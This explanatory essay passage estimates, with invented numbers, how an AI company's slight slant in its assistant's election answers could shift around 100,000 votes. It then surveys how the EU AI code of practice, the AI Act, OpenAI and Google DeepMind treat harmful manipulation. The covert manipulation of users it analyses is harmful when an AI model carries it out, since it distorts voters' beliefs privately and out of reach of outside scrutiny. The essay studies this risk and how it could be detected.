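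### A small slant and many users

The following example uses invented numbers to show how a weak effect could matter. Suppose 10 million people ask the same assistant about an election, which is about half of the Americans who told Pew they were doing this. Suppose the company slants the answers slightly, and this changes the vote of 1 user in 100:

10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 votes

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one person through recruited conversations costs $48 to $74, so a campaign would have to spend $4.8 million to $7.4 million to persuade 100,000 people. An AI company would pay almost nothing to persuade that many, because its users already come to it.

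The effect of 1 in 100 is about what Kalla found for a policy, and votes for candidates are probably harder to change, judging by Kalla and Broockman's field experiments. The example also assumes that all 10 million people vote, that nobody notices the slant, that no other assistant counteracts it, and that users would otherwise have read something neutral. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

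| Change to the example | Net votes changed |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 |
| Only half of the users vote | 50,000 |
| The slant changes 1 vote in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| A rival assistant with 5 million users has an equal slant the other way | 50,000 |
| Users would otherwise have read something with the same slant | 0 |

If 100,000 votes were spread evenly across the 435 House districts, that would be about 230 per district, enough to change the result only in extremely close races. No poll could detect a shift that small. Researchers would be more likely to find the slant by checking the assistant's answers, for example by asking it matching questions about both parties' candidates every week.

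An outside propagandist who plants a rumour can mislead only the people who ask about it before the tools correct it, perhaps a few thousand instead of 10 million. The company's advantage comes from controlling a source that many people consult, as owners of popular newspapers and television channels always have, and has little to do with how cheaply AI generates text. But an assistant answers each user privately, whereas readers can compare what a newspaper printed.

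### How companies and the EU classify the risk

European rules come closest to covering this case. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks from their most capable models: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and "harmful manipulation". The last means strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

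OpenAI and Google DeepMind have changed how their safety frameworks treat persuasion in different ways. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tracks severe risks, included persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would address it through its rules for how models behave and its ban on using its products for political campaigning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

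A framework designed to detect unusually powerful persuasion could easily miss a small slant across many users, because the effect on each person is so weak. The EU code's reference to large populations covers this case better. But if the company had chosen the slant itself, it would be assessing its own conduct.

The AI Act also bans some manipulation, whether or not a company has signed the code. Tappin discusses Article 5(1)(a), which prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to lead people to make "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if this causes significant harm or is likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines explain how to establish what someone would otherwise have decided. In the example above, the slant changed the vote of one user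 in every 100, and no court could identify which one.
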